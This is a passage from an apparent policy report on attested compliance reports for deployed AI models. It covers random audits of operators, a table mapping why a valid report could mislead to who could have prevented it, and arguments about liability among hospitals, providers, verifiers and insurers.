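Regulators can reduce the risk by requiring each report to state which condition it covers and what the measurement leaves out. They should also keep randomly auditing some operators whose reports are valid, to look for breaches the reports miss. If auditors visited 100 such operators and found that five had breached a condition unnoticed, the regulator could estimate that roughly 5% of operators with valid reports have undetected breaches.

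### Who pays when a valid report was wrong

Suppose the hospital's reports were valid all year, a patient died, and investigators then found that the log was missing the fatal recommendation. The patient's family, the insurer and the provider had all relied on the reports. Who should pay depends partly on what went wrong:

| Why the valid report was misleading | Who could most easily have prevented it |
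|---|---|
| Someone extracted the chip's signing key | Whoever guards the server, or the chip maker |
| The measurement left out a settings file | Whoever designed or reviewed the image |
| The approved program could release an unlogged answer | The provider that approved it |
| The verifier accepted a revoked certificate | The verifier |

Ansari cites Kontosis, who finds that the AI Act gives duties to model developers but leaves it largely unsettled who is responsible for harm during deployment. Attested records could at least help a court establish the facts. In an example from Schnabl and colleagues, the operator of a self-driving car shows after an accident that the model in control had passed its audit.

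The hospital would like such proof to end its liability, since it did what the provider asked. Polinsky and Shavell's account of safety standards gives a reason not to allow this. A party that escapes liability by meeting a standard no longer pays for the harm that remains, so it engages in too much of the activity. A protected hospital might use the model for patients whose cases are too unusual for it. If the hospital stays liable to patients, it has a reason to limit the model's use, and its contracts can let it recover money from whoever caused the failure.

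Recovering the money could be difficult. AMD and Intel already disclaim physical attacks. A reviewer who earned $144,000 is unlikely to accept liability for a $50 million loss, and a small verification company could go bankrupt. The parties might also never learn which cause applied, because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. The hospital would need an insurer that agrees beforehand to pay even if nobody can explain why the report was wrong.
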